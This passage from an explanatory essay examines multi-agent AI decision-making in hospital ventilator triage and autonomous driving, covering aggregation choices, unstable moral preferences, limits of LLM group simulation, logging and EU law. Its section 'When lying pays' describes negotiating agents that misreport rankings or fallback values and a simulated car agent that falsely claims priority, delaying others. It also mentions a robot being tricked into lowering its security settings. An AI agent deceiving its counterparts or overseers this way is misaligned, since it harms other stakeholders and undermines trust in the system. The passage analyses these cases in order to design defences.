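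Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The safety lead helped mainly because teams then tested the program and fixed the problems they found. The written requirements seem to have helped by making each agent more cautious.

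The same problem could affect a triage council. In the triage debate described earlier, both agents ended up promising patients more medicine than the hospital had. An agent responsible for the whole plan might have caught this. But Srinivasan and colleagues gave the whole team the same goals, whereas stakeholder agents have different ones. A lead agent with the power to overrule them would need its own standard for a good decision, and the hospital would have to choose that standard before the debate began.

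## Who is represented, and who answers for the result?

Before agents start to negotiate, their designers make three choices that can decide the outcome. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers identify those views) and aggregation (how they combine them).

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two ventilator policies. One ranks all patients by chance of survival, and the other reserves some ventilators for people with long illnesses. The hospital asks five doctors, who prefer the ranking, and three people with long illnesses, who prefer the reserve. If each person has one vote, the ranking wins. Any one of the changes in the table reverses the result.

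| What the hospital changes | Rank by survival | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 |
| Standing: three disability groups also get a vote each | 5 | 6 |
| Measurement: it infers views from choices between pairs of patients, and two doctors' choices fit the reserve | 3 | 5 |
| Aggregation: it adds up strength of preference, which is 1 for each doctor and 3 for each patient | 5 | 9 |

Baum's vehicle example is a self-driving car that can go faster to save its passengers time or slower to save energy. If the car learns only from its passengers, people harmed by its pollution have no standing, and the car will probably go fast. Measurement matters when a passenger drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly, because the car would learn opposite preferences from her driving record and from a questionnaire. Aggregation matters too, since a car that updates its habits after every trip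 gives frequent travellers more influence than they would have with one vote per person. Baum mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned vulgar language from a minority of users who kept writing to it.

The agents can't make these choices themselves, because somebody must first decide which agents will discuss them and how the discussion ends. Baum concludes that designers who defer to society's views still impose some of their own. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. A hospital therefore has good reason to publish all three choices in advance. Asking people is still worthwhile, because a designer who picks the voters and the voting rule has less control than one who picks the policy.

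### People's answers change

Designers often learn someone's moral views by asking which of two patients should get a kidney and fitting weights to the answers. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), for example, people recruited online compared all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients. This method assumes that people would give the same answers a week later.

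Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption by repeating some pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people. When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people chose the same patient more than 99 percent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they made their usual choice only 86 to 88 percent of the time, and only five people were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. Someone who picks the same patient 86 percent of the time will give conflicting answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24 percent of the time.

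Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice, and they wavered more when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when choosing between the patients involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, possibly because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Programs trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

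Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow a person's earlier answer, the later one or neither. A person's choices alone can't settle this, because they don't show why the person changed their mind. In both studies, members of the public answered questions about imaginary patients over two weeks at most, so doctors may be more consistent, and views may change more over several years.

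Knowing that its user's answers waver can help a stakeholder agent negotiate. If the agent learned from a single session, it might push hard for Ana even though its user would have chosen Ben the next day. If it learned from several sessions, it could treat the case as nearly a tie and concede it in return for something its user consistently cares about.

### Can a language model speak for a group?

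A cheaper method is to tell a language model to answer as a member of a group. Researchers have mostly tested this with opinion surveys, where they can compare the model's answers with those of real people.

Simulated people tend to be too alike. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers had on average only 23 or 24 percent of the spread of real ones, depending on the sampling method. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers when simulating groups that differ strongly in reality. This may be partly because models make little use of what they have learned about groups. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found that the internal workings of Mistral-7B, a small older model, partly reflected how real groups differ. But replacing the simulated person's entire demographic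 identity in the instructions changed the model's predictions by an amount less than 2 percent as large as their error.

Simulations can also be accurate overall but poor for one group. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator's agreement with real answers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 for conservatives. The subgroups were small, so the paper calls such gaps suggestive. Disputed cases are the ones that need negotiation, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human moral judgments well when people agreed and less well as they disagreed more.

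Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's full sets of answers instead of single answers. For each real respondent to a 100-question survey, they found the most similar simulated respondent and the most similar other real one. To focus on the people each sample matched worst, they divided the 95th percentile of the distances to simulated respondents by the 95th percentile of the distances to real ones. A score of 1 means the simulation matches these people as well as another sample of real people does.

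On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Drawing each answer separately at random from the real answers scored 1.16, even though this ignores how one person's opinions fit together. A statistical model that included links between pairs of answers scored 1.04. The comparison favours these two methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Larger language models and other settings sometimes beat random drawing but never the statistical model.

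An agent that speaks for disabled patients might therefore give something like an average opinion and miss, say, a religious patient's unusual views about life support. It may also give the wrong reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models can agree with people's moral judgments without attributing the same motives to those involved. This would matter in argumentation, where the outcome depends on the reasons given.

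*Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, personas and examples narrowed the gap between a model's answers and those of its target group but didn't close it. That evidence comes from surveys, so it may not apply to negotiations, and the newest models may represent groups better. Still, a hospital should have members of the group check what its agent says on their behalf and let them correct it before the decision takes effect.

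### How much should each agent count?

Designers must also set the agents' weights. In the earlier bargain over ventilators, the agent for saving lives preferred Policy X, the agent for people with long-term illnesses preferred Policy Z, and Policy Y was a compromise. If the agents use the Nash product without lotteries, three reasonable ways of setting the weights lead to three different policies.

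| Basis for the weights | Saving lives | Long illness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | Y |
| Credence: the director is 80 percent sure that saving lives is the right aim | 0.80 | 0.20 | X |
| Stakes: people with long illnesses have three times as much to lose | 0.25 | 0.75 | Z |

When agents represent people, the result of equal weighting depends on how the hospital divides people into groups, even though equal weights seem fair. If the hospital assigns one agent each to people with lung, heart and kidney disease, and these three agents count equally with the one for saving lives, saving lives has a weight of 0.25 and Z wins.

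Weighting moral theories by credence makes sense when one person is unsure which theory is right, but less so when agents represent patients. Patients could reasonably object that their interests shouldn't count for less because the director doubts a theory.

Weighting by stakes gives the most influence to the people with the most to lose. The Nash product does not account for the size of the stakes, so the hospital would have to add them through the weights, which requires a common scale of loss. Baum points out that some people refuse to trade certain values at all. If one person thinks nobody may pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may restrict driving, both could claim infinite stakes.

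### When lying pays

Agents can gain by lying even if the weights are fixed. In the earlier Borda vote on the last ventilator, Carla won with 1.1 points, ahead of Ana with 1.0 and Ben with 0.9. The first agent has a weight of 0.3 and ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carla last. If it falsely ranks Ben above Ana, Ben's score rises to 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 and he wins. The agent gains because it prefers Ben to Carla.

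A better voting rule can't remove this problem completely, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one winner from every possible combination of rankings, without using chance, when at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a version for procedures in which people submit scores or exchange offers. Unless there is a dictator, somebody's best move in such a procedure will sometimes depend on what the others do.

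In the bargain over ventilator policy, an agent gains nothing by multiplying all its scores by ten, but it can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal, when the ventilators would stand idle. If both agents score idle ventilators at 0 and have equal weights, the Nash product is highest for Y, which the second agent scores at 4. If the second agent instead claims that idle ventilators are worth 3.5 to it, the product is highest for Z, which it scores at 8. But if the first agent also exaggerates, claiming a value of 7, no policy is acceptable to both and the ventilators stand idle.

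The simplest defence is to check facts. A hospital can look up how ill a patient is, which would stop the false claims of status that could fool RobEthiChor's robots, and it can make its own estimate of the fallback's value. This defence doesn't cover how strongly somebody holds a moral view, because the hospital has no way to look that up.

Some procedures remove the incentive to lie in special cases. If everybody's preferences are single-peaked, as in the example of how many ventilators to hold back, nobody gains by lying when the middle voter's favourite wins. This fails when the agents disagree along more than one dimension. Drawing one agent at random and following its ranking also removes the incentive to lie, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Economists have also designed payments that charge people for the losses their claims impose on others. These might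 work for two cars at a junction, but in triage they would favour the rich.

In *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022) simulated five cars at a junction where the traffic light turned green for any car that claimed priority, as an ambulance might. Over 800 runs of each scenario, a car that lied about its priority arrived sooner on average, and it delayed the others, including the car that really had priority. Agents that meet repeatedly can keep track of who lied, and Frasheri and colleagues suggest that cars record one another's claims so that a car that lies occasionally will eventually be caught. They didn't test this, and catching the car later wouldn't recover the time an ambulance had already lost.

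People can also manipulate the earlier choices about whose views count. A later paper by Baum, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that some of this manipulation is good and some is bad, so society needs ethics to tell the two apart and governance to act on that judgment. For example, a campaign to give disabled patients a vote and a company's attempt to fill a panel with its own customers would both change the result by changing who takes part.

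### Keeping a record

Frasheri and colleagues' traffic simulation illustrates their framework, Caesar. They named it after Julius Caesar because several senators killed him together, which raises the question of who was responsible. A Caesar agent runs three checks on each request and can log the result of each check.

Suppose somebody tells a robot in a care home to increase a patient's dose. The robot first checks the request against its own rules, and refuses if the dose would be harmful. It then checks its safety, security and privacy settings, including whether this person has permission to change doses. Finally, it estimates how far it can trust the sender, based on the sender's position and past behaviour. Frasheri and colleagues also want agents to record changes in their own roles and degree of autonomy, and to sign their messages digitally so that no sender can deny sending a request.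 After an accident, investigators might discover from these records that somebody had tricked the robot into lowering its security settings.

Caesar doesn't specify how agents should resolve moral conflicts, and the simulation included only a few of its elements. A negotiating system would also need to record the offers, the weights, the fallback, and who wrote any rules that decided the result, such as Jiminy's priority rules. A complete log would show what happened, but somebody would still have to decide who should answer for it.

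Two reviews from 2026 found that this question is still open in medicine. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles. One common concern was that an agent's error can pass through several others until nobody can trace the harm to a single program or person. The whole system can be hard to understand even if each agent is easy to understand alone, and clinicians may trust a recommendation more because several agents agree on it. The review also cites evidence that people working in a team with AI tend to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole gets the credit for successes. Proposed remedies include readable records of the agents' messages and rules that divide responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians in advance.

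*Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources. Accountability was a theme in 22 of them, but human oversight was a theme in only four. Only 12 studied systems that met the review's strict definition of an agent. These counts measure what researchers write about, not how often harm occurs. The proposed remedies, including the paper's own framework, still need testing in hospitals. Since responsibility can be spread among agents as well as people, a hospital should at least name one person who answers for the whole system.

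### Should agents advise or decide?

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, argue that agents should advise people. In their design, people and agents examine a problem together, a human must give final approval to any change in how the system behaves, and the system logs the reasoning. Their best argument is that agents may be unable to interpret moral values in context, and that if an agent adapts by itself, the people responsible may no longer understand its behaviour. Requiring human approval also gives a patient's family a person to question.

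The best argument for letting agents decide is that human approval can be an empty formality. Xie and colleagues warn that this may happen to oversight of such systems. A doctor who signs whatever the agents propose takes the blame without much control. If she overrides them, she may undo a policy that patients helped to negotiate. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that people can be overloaded, may lose concentration when moral problems are rare, and struggle when they must abruptly take over from an automated car.

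*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards for medical agents that decide with little or no live supervision. Each agent would have a profile of the patient's values and wishes, and would consult an ethical reasoning module that records the trade-offs it considered. A human could reject any decision, and would have to step in when a decision passed a set threshold, for example because it involved a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. The system would record that person's identity.

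In ventilator triage, these safeguards lead to much the same arrangement as Jonker and colleagues' proposal. Taking a ventilator from a patient is usually irreversible, so a human would have to be involved anyway. It seems best for agents to advise on the policy, for the hospital or a regulator to approve it, and for doctors to handle exceptions. A car that is about to crash can't wait for approval, so a regulator has to examine its rules before the car goes on the road.

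Lawmakers have taken different approaches to AI prescribing. Li and colleagues report that China prohibited automatically generated prescriptions in 2022 and requires an identifiable physician to take responsibility. In the United States, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2025 would let AI systems qualify as practitioners who can prescribe medicine, according to Bisson and colleagues.

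### What EU law requires

According to Li and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk medical systems to have risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, a conformity assessment, and monitoring after the product goes on sale. Many of the EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

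The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products, such as many medical devices, that need independent safety approval under certain other EU laws. Triage software may belong to both groups, so developers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

The European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk duties into account when it writes new rules under vehicle-approval law, but those duties don't apply directly to cars. The 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to build in data recording and to report safety-related incidents. A separate system that manages road traffic, for example by assigning right of way at junctions, may count as high-risk under the Act if safety depends on it. The high-risk duties would then apply from December 2027.

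The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. A hospital that let agents allocate ventilators without human involvement would therefore need to show that an exception applied.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. If defective products from several companies cause the same harm, the victim can claim full compensation from any of those companies, so a patient's family wouldn't have to work out each company's share of the blame. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, which could include the agents' logs. The family would still have to show that a product was defective, and software that correctly carried out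 an unfair agreement might not count as defective.
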